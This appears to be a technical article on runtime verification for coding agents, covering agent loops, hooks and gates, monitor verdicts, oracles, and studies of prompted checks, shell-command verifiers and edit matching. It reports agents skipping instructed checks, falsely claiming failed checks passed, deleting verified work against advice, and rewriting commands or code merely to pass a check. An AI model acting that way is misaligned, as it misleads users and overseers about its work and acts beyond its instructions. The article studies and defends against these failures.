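# Runtime verification for coding agents: checks before an action, checks after a file change, and tests that a generated check can fail

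## Where a coding agent's work can be checked

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the tool runtime or harness, carries out each tool call and returns the result. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents of this kind. Users usually ask for verification in the prompt, with instructions such as to run the tests, look at the output and not report success too early. Runtime verification moves that work into the runtime, which runs checks at fixed moments whether or not the model triggers them. The checks also need to be tested, because a language model may have written them and a test that cannot fail won't catch errors.

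### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's agent. The runtime assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the local environment (the current folder and the shell) and the user's request. The model then either requests a tool call or writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. When the model requests a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

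Take a small task. A Python file, `dates.py`, contains a function `is_leap_year` whose whole body is `return year % 4 == 0`. It therefore returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year. The user asks for a fix, and the run might go like this:

1. The model requests a shell command that prints `dates.py`. The runtime runs the command and appends the file's contents to the prompt.
2. The model requests an edit that adds the rule for century years. The runtime writes the new version to disk and appends a short confirmation.
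3. The model requests a run of the tests in `test_dates.py`. The runtime runs them and appends what they print: four passed.
4. The model writes that it has fixed the function and that the tests pass. This message contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

During a run, information about the computer reaches the model only as text in the prompt, and the model can act on the computer only through the runtime. The runtime is therefore a natural place for checks, though its reach is limited. Bolin notes that in Codex, the sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can use, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

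The loop does not require step 3. A turn ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, so it ends the same way if the model goes straight from the edit to the closing message. The loop does not compare that message with anything. To find out whether the tests ran, a reader has to look at the trace, which is the run's record of instructions, tool calls, outputs and messages. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that even a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified, or where an execution went wrong.

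### Three points for a check

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of verifying agents by whether they apply before, during or after the execution of a plan. For a coding agent, it helps to look more closely at the "during" stage, because the model chooses most tool calls only after receiving the previous result.

At the execution boundary, the model has proposed an action but the runtime has not yet carried it out. In step 2, the new line is in the request, but the file on disk is unchanged. Only a check at this point can prevent damage, because it can refuse the action. This matters when the action would delete a folder that has no backup or run a command against a live database. However, the check can use only the proposal and the current state of the computer. It can reject an edit outside the project folder, but it is harder to check whether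 the edited function gives the right answer for 1900 unless the runtime first applies the edit to a scratch copy and runs that.

After a file changes, the runtime can automatically run a post-change check that compiles the file, runs a linter (a program that looks for suspicious code without running it), and runs the related tests. This is too late to prevent a bad edit, but the model is still working on that code and the repair is usually small. However, these checks can also report errors caused by unfinished work. If the agent renames `is_leap_year` and three other files still use the old name, every check before the last edit will report errors. Those errors are real, but the agent's next edits would have removed them anyway.

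When the model writes its closing message, the runtime can hold the turn open, run the full test suite and return any failures to the model as new input. By then, unfinished work should no longer explain a failure, but a mistake from the second step may have twenty later edits on top of it. The completion check is also harder than the checks before an action or after a file change, because it has to establish that the agent did what the user asked as well as that the code runs.

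### Instruction and gate

An instruction in the prompt, such as "always run the tests before you finish", reaches the model alongside a growing amount of other text, and the model may not follow it. A gate is a check whose failure blocks the next step, whatever the model writes.

According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), the model follows a prompted rule most of the time but can break it in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it opens contains planted instructions (a prompt injection). For anything that must never happen, the company recommends permission settings and hooks, which are scripts that the runtime runs at fixed events. This is a vendor's advice on its own product, and the post offers no measurements to support it. However, the runtime executes a hook as code, so the hook does not depend on how the model interprets its prompt.

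Some automatic checks can block an agent's action, while others can only report a problem. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists what a hook can stop at each event. Before a tool call, a hook can block the call, and at the end of a turn, it can keep the model working. After a successful tool call, it can only send the model an error message as text, because the tool has already run. The hook guarantees that the message is delivered, but the model can still either fix the error or carry on. A designer who wants a stronger guarantee has to add a later check that can block, such as one that prevents the turn from ending while the error remains.

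Similarly, a check that the coding agent cannot skip can still reach the wrong verdict. Some hooks in Claude Code, for example, ask a language model for a decision. Anthropic explains that the runtime triggers these hooks every time, but their answers depend on the model's judgement rather than a fixed rule.

### The older meaning of runtime verification

The term "runtime verification" was in use long before coding agents. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, describes the field as the study of ways to watch a system while it runs, so that an observer can report a violation of the specification or, where possible, confirm that the system keeps to it. Unlike model checking, which explores all the states of a model of the system in advance, runtime verification needs no such model. A monitor reads one execution, event by event, and gives a verdict on a stated property.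 Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, identify this reliance on a single execution as the feature that runtime verification shares with some forms of testing and with runtime enforcement, in which the monitor also intervenes, as a gate does. A clean verdict covers only the run that the monitor read, because the next run of the same agent on the same task may go differently.

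The property has to be exact. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write one of theirs as

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

where □ means "at every moment" and ◆ "at some moment in the past": whenever a destructive action occurs, an approval for it must have come earlier. They apply such rules to recorded runs, after the fact. In one run the agent searches a database, reads a record, obtains confirmation for a deletion and then deletes. The approval precedes the deletion, so the monitor raises no alarm. In another, a call sends data out with no approval anywhere in the log, and the matching rule for exports fires. The monitor reads the trace of messages and tool calls and has no access to the model's reasoning. It also depends on what the trace contains. If a log never records approvals, the formula above is still the right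 formula, but it fires on every deletion.

One might expect two verdicts, true and false. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, introduced a semantics with three, because a monitor has seen only part of an execution when it has to answer. (LTL, linear temporal logic, is a language for properties of sequences of events.) The definition, as given in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), looks at everything that could still happen. For a property ψ and the events so far, the verdict is

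- true, if every possible continuation satisfies ψ;
- false, if every possible continuation violates ψ;
- inconclusive, written "?", in all other cases.

In a small example from Bollig, a system emits the signal *p* for a while, then exactly one signal that is either *r* or *e*, then *p* forever. The signal *e* is an error, and the monitor checks that no error ever occurs. While the monitor has seen only *p*, either *r* or *e* could still come, so the verdict is "?". The verdict becomes permanently false if *e* arrives and permanently true if *r* arrives, because in this system no *e* can follow an *r*.

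That last step depends on a guarantee about how the system behaves, and nobody has one for a language model. For example, a single command can violate the property that the agent never deletes a file outside the project folder, but no command can establish it, because the next one might be the deletion. The property that every edit has a test run somewhere after it can't be confirmed or ruled out during the turn, because a missing test run may still come, and so may another edit. Only the end of the turn settles it, which is a reason to run that check when the agent claims the work is complete.

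### Why "not checked" is not "passed"

A verdict can stay open because the run is unfinished, as above, or because the monitor stopped before reaching a conclusion. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) presents monitors with the verdicts "yes", "no" and "end", where "end" means that the monitor stopped without a conclusion. A coding agent's check can end this way when it crashes or times out, when someone has mistyped the path to the script, or when a test run skips every test and so reports no failure.

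The runtime, however, must either carry out a proposed action or refuse it, so whoever designs the gate decides whether the third verdict allows the action or blocks it. In Claude Code, a hook that fails or times out lets the action proceed on most events, so a policy hook with a wrong path lets everything through. By default, even exit code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use to signal failure, does not block the action; exit code 2 does. Anthropic provides a setting that makes a failed hook block the action. The setting has no effect on hooks that run when the model tries to stop, because a block at that point sends the model back to work, and the model cannot repair a hook that will not run.

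Blocking an agent whenever a check gives no verdict could trap it in a loop that has nothing to do with its code. The runtime can instead record each check as "passed", "failed" or "not checked", and end the turn as "not checked" when there is no verdict. If it records a crashed check as "passed", the user will wrongly believe the code passed a check, and will have less reason to look for a fault than if no check existed.

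### Oracles, false alarms and missed faults

Every check needs something that decides whether a result is correct, which software testers call an oracle. It can be a test suite, a compiler, a reference program whose output serves as the standard, or a written specification. *Test oracle observation at runtime*, from the research project VALU3S, treats the specification as a classifier that divides behaviours into good and bad. Like any classifier, an oracle can accept a wrong result or reject a correct one.

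| | The fault is present | The fault is absent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **The check reports a fault** | Correct detection | False alarm |
| **The check reports no fault** | Missed fault | Correct pass |

The runtime has only the check's result, which determines the row. The check is needed because no one yet knows the column, which is whether a fault is actually present. A check that crashed or was skipped belongs in none of the four cells, so a runtime that counts it as "no fault reported" wrongly places it in the bottom row.

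If the four tests for `is_leap_year` cover the years 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, the old version of the function passes them all, so the suite can't detect the reported bug. A correct fix would fail a fifth test with values copied from Microsoft Excel, which counts 1900 as a leap year. If that test is also a gate, the false alarm wastes time and may lead the model to put the bug back, because that is the easiest way to pass.

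Checks before an action can also err by blocking a harmless command or missing a harmful one. Anthropic gives a sample hook that denies shell commands containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The hook blocks the removal of a temporary build folder, which is harmless in most projects, but misses `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing as `rm -rf`. How serious each error is depends on when the check runs. Before an action, a missed deletion may be permanent, while a needless refusal makes the agent try again.

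People tend to notice false alarms because they lose time over them, but a missed fault looks exactly like a correct pass. One way to tell the two apart is to put a known fault into the code and see whether the check reports it. Anyone can do this in a minute with the four original tests by restoring the line `return year % 4 == 0` and running the suite, which passes despite the fault.

Testers call such a deliberate fault a mutant and the technique mutation testing. Some writers on coding agents, however, use "mutation" for any change an agent makes to a file, so their "post-mutation check" is a check after an ordinary edit. Below, a *file change* is any creation, edit or deletion of a file by the agent, and a *seeded fault* is an error put into code or data to test a check. The word "mutation" appears only in "mutation score", the established name for the share of seeded faults in code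 that a test suite detects.

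## Asking for verification in the prompt: what comparisons found

An agent told in the prompt to verify its work may skip the checks, or run them and still produce no better code. Skipping was common in every count, though the samples were small. Experiments on code quality found little benefit from asking for harder or more specialised tests, although several could not have detected a modest benefit.

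### Whether agents run the checks

Sen (2026), in *KISS Sorcar*, describes an open-source coding agent that relies heavily on a long system prompt, the standing instructions that the runtime sends with every task. An early version told the model to run the required checks and fix any failures before finishing. Sen then analysed the logs of 91 real tasks. Ten of them changed code, and in seven of those ten the agent skipped linting and type checking entirely. (A type checker looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where a function expects a number.)

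The checks were skipped in seven of only ten tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 35% to 93%. The logs come from the developer's own system, and the count doesn't show whether the skipped checks would have found any errors. Still, even a 35% skip rate is far too high for anyone who relies on the instruction.

Sen responded with a stricter prompt. The new checklist lists the file types that require a check and the exact command, which the agent must run before finishing. The agent must also reread every modified file and compare the result with each of the user's requirements. Sen gives no compliance figure for the new wording.

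Results for another rule in the same prompt are a reason for caution. The prompt told the agent to begin every task by reading a file of project instructions, and at first it did so 46% of the time. More forceful wording raised compliance in integration tests, yet in 92% of the 91 logged tasks the agent never read the file. Some agents had printed the file with a shell command instead of the prescribed reading tool, so Sen's 92% may include tasks in which the agent did read it. Explicit prohibitions then raised compliance to 100%, but that result also came from integration tests, which had already been misleading once.

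*AgentLens* (2026) gives a second count, with a broader definition, in which at least 10 of 32 reviews of agent runs recorded a failure to verify as instructed. Some agents ran narrower checks than the prompt asked for. Others claimed that every check had passed when some had failed or the necessary tool was missing. The count also includes agents that exceeded a limit on retries, so it isn't a rate of skipped tests. The false claims are the most troubling of these failures because they mislead the user, just as a crashed check recorded as "passed" does.

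A runtime can repeat the request to verify when the agent submits its work, as the "recheck before finishing" message does in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), but how the agent responds still depends on the model.

### Asking for severe tests

Some prompt writers ask for more than routine testing. They borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a hypothesis is corroborated by surviving sincere attempts to refute it. They treat the program as the hypothesis and tell the model to try to make it fail with the most severe tests it can devise.

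*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a "skill" of this kind, a reusable set of instructions that the runtime loads as the system prompt. The skill tells the model to state a hypothesis about the required program, design severe tests against it, score their severity numerically and revise before answering. The study compared seven conditions to find out whether any benefit came from this procedure or merely from an organised prompt.

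The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming problems with hidden unit tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a large commercial model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B is a very small one that runs on an ordinary computer. The Qwen model had eight attempts at each problem. A language model graded outputs from all seven conditions against a rubric, but İşcan reports test results for only four of them.

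| Prompt | Contents | Sonnet 4.6, 163 problems | Qwen 0.5B, 164 problems, best of eight |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Vanilla | The task alone | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Labels only | Headings in Popper's vocabulary, with no procedure beneath them | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Labels and discipline | The headings plus numbered steps | – | – |
| Labels, discipline and severity | The same plus a formula for severity | – | – |
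| Full skill | The whole procedure | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Placebo | General good-practice advice of matching length, without Popper | 96.9% | 54.3% |
| Anti-skill | Instructions to look for confirmation | – | – |

If π is the share of problems solved under a given prompt, İşcan's two main comparisons are

effect of the headings = π(labels only) − π(vanilla)

effect of the added procedure = π(full skill) − π(labels only)

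On the small model, the headings added 22 percentage points and the procedure added nothing overall. The two prompts disagreed on 24 problems, but since their totals are equal, each must have solved 12 that the other failed. The placebo came within 2.4 points of the full skill, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.60). İşcan concludes that the gain came from the prompt's structure, not from the request for severe tests. "Structure" has to be read loosely, because the placebo did almost as well without any of the Popperian content.

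The small model's "best of eight" scores also need care, because they count a problem as solved if any of the eight attempts passes the hidden tests, and a user would still have to find the right attempt. When the same model used the Popperian rubric to choose among its own programs, it picked a correct one 25.6% of the time, no better than random selection. In 60% of cases, it chose the program at the same position in the list.

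The result for Sonnet is much less informative. İşcan preregistered the hypothesis that the skill would improve the score by five points. With the vanilla prompt, Sonnet failed only eight of the 163 problems, so even a perfect score would have been a gain of 4.9 points. İşcan acknowledges that this ceiling limits the result. A strong model might benefit from such a prompt on harder work, but this experiment couldn't have shown it.

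İşcan's study also gives a reason to be suspicious of reports that a verification prompt worked when a language model did the grading. The study's automated judge gave consistent scores, but it awarded 10 of 20 points for substance to an output that contained only the Popperian headings.

### When software runs the tests

İşcan's next experiment, reported in *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (2026), replaced the skill's written request for severe tests with tests that ordinary software executed. It used small code models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, without further training. For each task, a model wrote eight candidate programs. The baseline method ran the visible tests on them and returned the first candidate that passed. A separate set of hidden tests then checked whether that program was correct.

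İşcan compared this baseline with 26 other methods that used the same number of model calls. Some chose among the candidates by comparing their behaviour, some searched for counterexamples, and others tried to repair failed programs. None improved accuracy on the hidden tests.

This is not evidence against running tests, because the baseline already ran them. It suggests that, with these models, there was little left to gain from a more elaborate treatment of the same candidates. İşcan measured several causes:

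- On a set of 30 hard tasks, 16 had no correct program even among sixteen candidates. No method of selection can find a program that the model did not write.
- When a model was competent at a task, the candidates that passed the visible tests contained almost no remaining errors that a method could use to tell them apart.
- A selector is most useful when most of the candidates that pass the visible tests are wrong and a correct one is also available. That almost never happened. On two benchmarks built to provoke it, the intended bug appeared in 0 of 10 and 2 of 16 tasks, and never in the majority.

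Two changes to the software around the model did help. The standard code extractor had been discarding correct programs, for example when the model named a function `Add` but the test called `add`, or when it put prose around the code. A more tolerant extractor that also corrected the function name raised the number of tasks DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved from 29 to 41 on HumanEval+ and from 128 to 161 on MBPP+, another set of programming problems. No previously solved task failed on either benchmark. The Qwen models gained only one to four tasks, which could be chance. The other change was to stop generating candidates once enough of them agreed. This used about 19% fewer samples with no measured loss of accuracy. A more aggressive setting used 64% fewer but made two solved tasks fail.

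"No measured loss" is weaker than it sounds on a small sample. If a method harms none of *n* independent tasks, the upper limit on its true rate of harm, at 90% confidence, is

1 − 0.10^(1/*n*)

For 32 tasks the limit is 6.9%, and it takes 45 tasks to bring it below 5%. The same arithmetic applies to a gate that raises no false alarms during a short trial. A gate that wrongly stops one correct piece of work in fifteen could still complete 32 runs without a false alarm.

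These models are far weaker than those in commercial coding agents, and the problems are much smaller than a typical change to a software project. The experiments are useful mainly for their controls. Without the placebo and labels-only conditions, the 22-point gain would have seemed to come from severe testing.

### Naming a testing technique

An informal experiment from September 2026 tested a strong agent on a much larger task. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement the Zstd compression format in Rust. The experimenter compared 26 prompt conditions. One gave no advice on testing, and most of the others added a short request, such as to use test-driven development (writing tests before code), fuzzing (feeding the program random inputs), mutation testing or a particular proof tool. Four more conditions supplied longer skills. Each condition had 80 runs at each of two effort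 settings, and a run counted as correct only if the program passed every hidden test.

No instruction produced a large improvement, and the prompt without testing advice scored well above average. Agents told to use test-driven development did worse, although they wrote twice as many tests. The "Make no mistakes" prompt scored slightly higher than the plain prompt, but the agents' behaviour was indistinguishable between the two. A short skill scored highest. It asked the agent to list areas likely to contain subtle bugs and to devise checks whose results would differ under plausible misreadings. It also asked the agent to derive results again in a fresh context, but agents almost never did this.

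The ranking of the conditions is not reliable. If about half the runs pass, the uncertainty with 80 runs is roughly 11 percentage points either way for one condition, and about 15 points for the difference between two. With 30 conditions, some will look good by luck. One popular skill scored almost as well as the plain prompt over 160 runs. But in 16 of those runs the agent either never opened the skill or opened it late, and all 16 passed. The runs that the skill influenced scored below average.

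The transcripts are more informative than the ranking. Agents usually wrote their normal tests and added a superficial version of whatever the prompt had named:

- Differential testing compares independent implementations of the same thing. None of the 160 runs built two full implementations, and some agents wrote the same bug into both versions of a part.
- Of the 160 fuzzing runs, only 10 generated inputs with a realistic structure. Half of those found real bugs, so the technique was useful when an agent applied it properly.
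- When the prompt asked for an audit after the code was complete, 152 agents performed one and 151 of them reported an issue and changed something. Overall, the audited programs were correct about as often as those from the plain prompt.

Some agents identified a likely bug and still wrote a check that could not catch it. Zstd requires the program to handle certain streams of bits in reverse order, and many agents got this wrong. One agent identified the risk, derived the expected behaviour separately and wrote a test for it. But its test input was a palindrome, so the test passed with the bits in the wrong order. A stricter instruction to write and run a test would not have helped, because the agent had done both.

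The experiment covers one task and one model family, and its author published the results quickly, without fully describing the method. Agents given the plain prompt also wrote tests, so there is no comparison with agents that did no testing. The experiment therefore offers evidence on whether a short request improves agents' existing testing habits, but not on how much those habits contribute.

### Changing the runtime around the model

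In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the prompt with other parts of the runtime. They began with a minimal GPT-5.4 agent whose only tool was a shell. In each round, the agent attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice. A second agent analysed the traces, and a third edited the runtime and recorded which tasks each edit should fix. The next round tested those predictions, and the system withdrew edits that had not worked.

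Over ten rounds, the share of successful attempts rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. The 77.0% is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the best result from several versions tested on the same tasks that guided the edits. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, the finished runtime scored 75.6% and the starting version 75.2%, a difference of two issues. The finished runtime used 12% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

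To find the source of the gain, Lin and colleagues put one part of the finished runtime at a time into the starting version.

| Part added | Contents | Score | Change in points |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | One shell tool and a minimal prompt | 69.7% | – |
| Long-term memory | Twelve written lessons | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | A larger shell tool that shows relevant hints and blocks some commands | 73.0% | +3.3 |
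| Middleware | Code around the agent loop, with a hook that forces a final check | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | The finished runtime | 77.0% | +7.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the tools, middleware and memory, not the prompt. That is a fair reading of the table, but some of the differences are tiny. One task is worth 1.1 points, so the middleware's gain and the prompt's loss each amount to two tasks. They don't report how many runs per task the ablation used, and they give no error bars. Repeating the experiment could plausibly reverse the sign of either result.

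The table also does not compare asking for verification with enforcing it. The largest gain came from memory, which consists of written lessons that the model can ignore, just as it can ignore the system prompt. Lin and colleagues added the system prompt without the other parts, although they say its rules depend on those parts. They did not test the finished runtime without the prompt, so the prompt's effect there is unknown.

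The middleware row comes closest to measuring verification directly, because the middleware's hook makes the agent run a check that resembles the benchmark's own. With the middleware alone, the agent passed all four easy tasks. Its score on the 30 hard tasks fell from 51.7% to 50.0%, and it took more turns on them. The middleware also warns about risky command patterns, so even this row doesn't isolate the effect of verification.

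The three parts that helped gained a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the finished runtime, which combined all four parts, gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks, memory alone reached 63.3%, ten points more than all four parts together. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, middleware and prompt all push the agent towards similar final checks, so together they waste turns on repeated checking. A cleaner test of verification would keep the model, tools and memory fixed and compare the same check as an instruction and as a gate.

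### Where an instruction may be enough

An instruction in a prompt takes a minute to write and works in nearly any coding agent, whereas someone has to write a hook for a particular runtime and keep its commands up to date. An instruction can also cover checks that no simple script can perform, such as whether the finished work meets every point of the user's request. Some wording also matters. İşcan cites a 2024 experiment by Fagadau and colleagues with 124,800 prompts for GitHub's Copilot, in which worked examples and a summary of the task improved correctness, but changes of grammatical mood and tense did not.

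Sen's agent, which leaves its final checks to the prompt, passed 62.2% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 58% for Claude Code with the same model. Sen attributes the result to the prompt and the agent's architecture together. He did not test them separately, so it is unclear how much the verification rules contributed, but the score suggests that an agent can be competitive without enforced checks.

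In the Zstd experiment, one official testing skill was more than 20,000 tokens long, including its reference file. It raised the cost of a run by 26% at medium effort and 41% at the higher setting but did not improve correctness.

One of Lin and colleagues' case studies gives some evidence that a well-aimed instruction can help. The agent had to rebuild a database from a damaged log. In a failed run, it looked at the five rows it could read, guessed the missing values by multiplying each row number by 100, confirmed that there were eleven rows and stopped. The hidden checker compared the values and rejected the result. New rules in the prompt then told the agent to reread the task's requirements and to check what the evaluator would check. Both runs passed in the next round, and the task passed in every later round. The evidence is modest, since one of the two original runs had also passed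 and the same round gave the agent control over the shell's time limit. Still, the rules addressed the mistake in the failed run, where the agent had checked the number of rows but not whether their contents were correct.

In another case, the instruction was not enough. The agent had to render an image, and in both runs it produced a correct file, checked it and then deleted it while tidying up, even though the prompt advised against destroying verified work. The next version of the runtime added more explicit rules and a guard in the shell tool. The agent still tried to delete the image in both runs, but the guard blocked the command before it ran, and both attempts passed.

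## Checks before a command or edit takes effect

The guard on the shell tool blocked a harmful deletion. Checks before execution can also stop invalid actions, such as a command with a nonexistent flag or an edit to text that is no longer in the file. They can enforce a project's own rules too, such as a ban on a certain build command. Such a rule usually starts as a sentence in a document, and someone has to turn it into code before a runtime can enforce it.

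### Invalid shell commands

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a verifier that inspects shell commands before they run. It applies three checks:

- The syntax check uses `bash -n`, which makes the shell parse a command without executing it. This exposes an unclosed quotation mark, for example.
- The binary check uses `which` to look for the named program on the computer.
- The flag check compares each option, such as `--force`, with a list that the verifier extracts from the program's help text and manual.

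For about 9% of the tools in the study, the verifier could not extract any flags. In those cases it gives no verdict on the flags and lets the command through.

Althoubi tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples from tldr, a collection of short command guides that people write. The other 7,944 were faulty variants, split equally among missing programs, broken syntax, invalid long flags (`--word`) and invalid short flags (`-x`).

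| Checks in use | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands rejected |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Syntax and binary | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, binary and long flags | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, with no verdict on ambiguous flags | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The flag check caused all 198 false alarms. In each case, the program accepted a flag that the verifier had not found in the help text. Althoubi gives the example of `grep --colour`, a British spelling that grep accepts but that a parser of its help text may miss. The false alarms were spread over 95 tools, with at most eight for any one tool.

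About 30% of the false alarms involved a single dash followed by several letters, such as `-rn`, which could be one flag or two. When the verifier gave no verdict on these groups, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and the detection rate stayed the same. However, none of the invalid commands in the benchmark contained a faulty flag of this form, so the test could not have shown a drop in detection.

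The benchmark's design makes the 95.8% detection rate less impressive. Althoubi used `bash -n` and `which` to confirm that the faulty commands were invalid, and the verifier then used the same two programs to find them, which guaranteed perfect scores in those two categories. For flags, the benchmark and the verifier both relied on lists from the same kinds of help text. The verifier caught 91.6% of the invalid flags, close to the 91.1% of tools for which it had a list. The detection rate therefore mostly measures how many tools have readable help text. The false-alarm rate is more informative because people wrote the valid commands without this verifier in mind.

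Many of these faulty commands would also have failed visibly without a check. If a program is missing, the shell reports "command not found", and the model can correct the command on its next turn. An early check is more useful when a command has several parts. The line `rm -r dist; buildtool` deletes the old build even if `buildtool` isn't installed. Checking the whole line first would prevent that deletion. Once the verifier has a tool's flag list, it takes about 2.6 milliseconds per command, so there is little reason to skip it for speed.

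### What a 10% false-alarm rate means in use

Suppose an agent issues 100 commands, of which 5 are invalid. With all three checks, the expected results are:

- 5 × 0.958 ≈ 4.8 invalid commands caught and 0.2 missed
- 95 × 0.10 = 9.5 valid commands rejected

That makes about 14.3 alarms, of which only a third are real. In Althoubi's benchmark, 97.5% of the alarms were real, but 80% of the commands were invalid, which is a higher error rate than any usable agent has.

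In general, if *p* is the share of commands that are invalid, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With these values of *d* and *f*, most alarms are real only if more than 9.5% of an agent's commands are invalid. If 1% of the commands are invalid, about 9% of alarms are real.

If the flag check blocks commands, each false alarm makes the agent rewrite a command that was fine. The obvious rewrite is to drop the flag, which can be dangerous. With `--dry-run`, many programs only show what they would do, so an agent that removes the flag to pass the check will actually carry out those actions.

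As a remedy, Althoubi lets only the syntax and binary checks block a command and turns doubts about flags into warnings. In the example, if the five errors have the same mix as in the benchmark, the gate blocks two or three of them and no valid commands. Six or seven valid commands run with an unnecessary warning. Althoubi also lists cases where the gate can wrongly block a command. `bash -n` rejects an incomplete fragment that a user may still be typing, and `which` doesn't find aliases, shell functions or programs that the current session has just added to its search path. The second problem could not appear in the benchmark, because Althoubi kept only commands whose programs `which` could find.

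The 10% is also an average over many tools, while an agent uses a few of them constantly. If the list lacks a flag that the agent passes to `git` at every commit, every commit raises a false alarm, whereas a missing flag for an obscure image converter may never matter. Anyone considering such a check can replay the commands in their own agent's logs and count the alarms. Althoubi tried only 42 commands from a real model, all of them valid, so the study gives no estimate of how often agents write invalid ones.

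### Edits that land in the wrong place

The model has to specify where an edit belongs. In the search-and-replace format, it quotes the old text and supplies the new text. In a unified diff, it also quotes a few unchanged lines around the change. In other formats, it gives line numbers or the name of a function to replace.

Suppose an agent reads a five-line settings file and decides to raise `RETRIES` from 3 to 5. Before that edit takes effect, another edit adds an import at the top of the file.

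| Line | When the agent read the file | After the import | After "replace line 3 with `RETRIES = 5`" |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | `LIMIT = 100` | `import os` | `import os` |
| 2 | `TIMEOUT = 30` | `LIMIT = 100` | `LIMIT = 100` |
| 3 | `RETRIES = 3` | `TIMEOUT = 30` | `RETRIES = 5` |
| 4 | `VERBOSE = False` | `RETRIES = 3` | `RETRIES = 3` |
| 5 | `CACHE = True` | `VERBOSE = False` | `VERBOSE = False` |
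| 6 | | `CACHE = True` | `CACHE = True` |

The runtime reports success, and the file is valid Python. But `TIMEOUT` has disappeared, and `RETRIES` is still 3 because Python uses the last value a program assigns. Nothing fails until another part of the program uses `TIMEOUT`.

A search-and-replace for `RETRIES = 3` would have found the setting on line 4 and changed it correctly. If someone had meanwhile changed the value to 4, the search would have found no match, and the runtime would have returned an error. The agent could then have read the file again.

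Althoubi measured this difference with 640 edits to 224 Python files, fixing the intended final file for each edit in advance so that every attempt could be classified as correct, a visible failure or a silent failure. The tests then simulated drift between reading and editing by changing the indentation and adding or removing lines above the target.

| How the edit specifies its place | Correct without drift | Correct after drift | Silently wrong after drift |
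| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Search-and-replace, exact match | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, ignoring differences in spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, fuzzy match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Function name | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7%, even without drift |

When edits used line numbers, a shift of one line corrupted 99.1% of the files. This is almost inevitable, since the old number then points to the wrong line. The study doesn't show how often files shift between reading and editing in practice, but an agent can cause a shift itself by adding a line in one edit and then using its old line numbers in the next. Edits that used function names failed because some files contain two functions with the same name.

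The zeros for exact search depend on what the runtime does when the quoted text occurs more than once. When the runtime took the first match, Althoubi found silent errors in about 2% of edits. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), 11 of 97 search-and-replace edits went wrong, all because the runtime changed the first of several matches. Repeated text was common in that paper's prose documents and JavaScript files. In the settings file, if a model quoted only `= 3` and replaced it with `= 5`, the runtime would match `TIMEOUT = 30` first and change the timeout to 50.

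Claude Code's edit tool rejects any edit whose old text doesn't match exactly one place in the file, as Jayaraman (2026) explains in *How Coding Agents Edit Files*. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* argues for the same policy. Its agent receives a list of the changes after each edit, but by then a wrong edit is already in the file. The model has to detect and undo it, and the mistake and its correction both stay in the prompt. If the runtime rejects the ambiguous edit, the model only has to quote more of the surrounding text.

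### How loosely an editor should match

In Althoubi's test, exact matching applied fewer than one in five edits after drift, and a single wrong space is enough to block an edit. Many runtimes therefore try looser matches when the exact one fails. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has a chain of nine matching methods. One of them finds the first and last lines of the quoted block and, when there are several candidates, accepts a middle section with a similarity score as low as 0.3.

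*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found no agreement on how closely an edit must match the text in the file. It reports that OpenCode uses nine stages of matching for some models, and that Gemini CLI asks a language model to repair the edit if its other attempts fail. Mistral Vibe, by contrast, replaced fuzzy matching between April and July with a requirement for a single exact match, and it returns an error if there is any ambiguity.

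Althoubi's results support the stricter choice for edits with several parts. Each part of such an edit quotes less text, and fuzzy matching put 39.3% of these edits in the wrong place. It rejected none of them, so all of those errors were silent. For edits in one place, the 2.3% error rate may be acceptable if tests or a reviewer will check the result.

As a compromise, Althoubi proposes a procedure called Robust-Apply:

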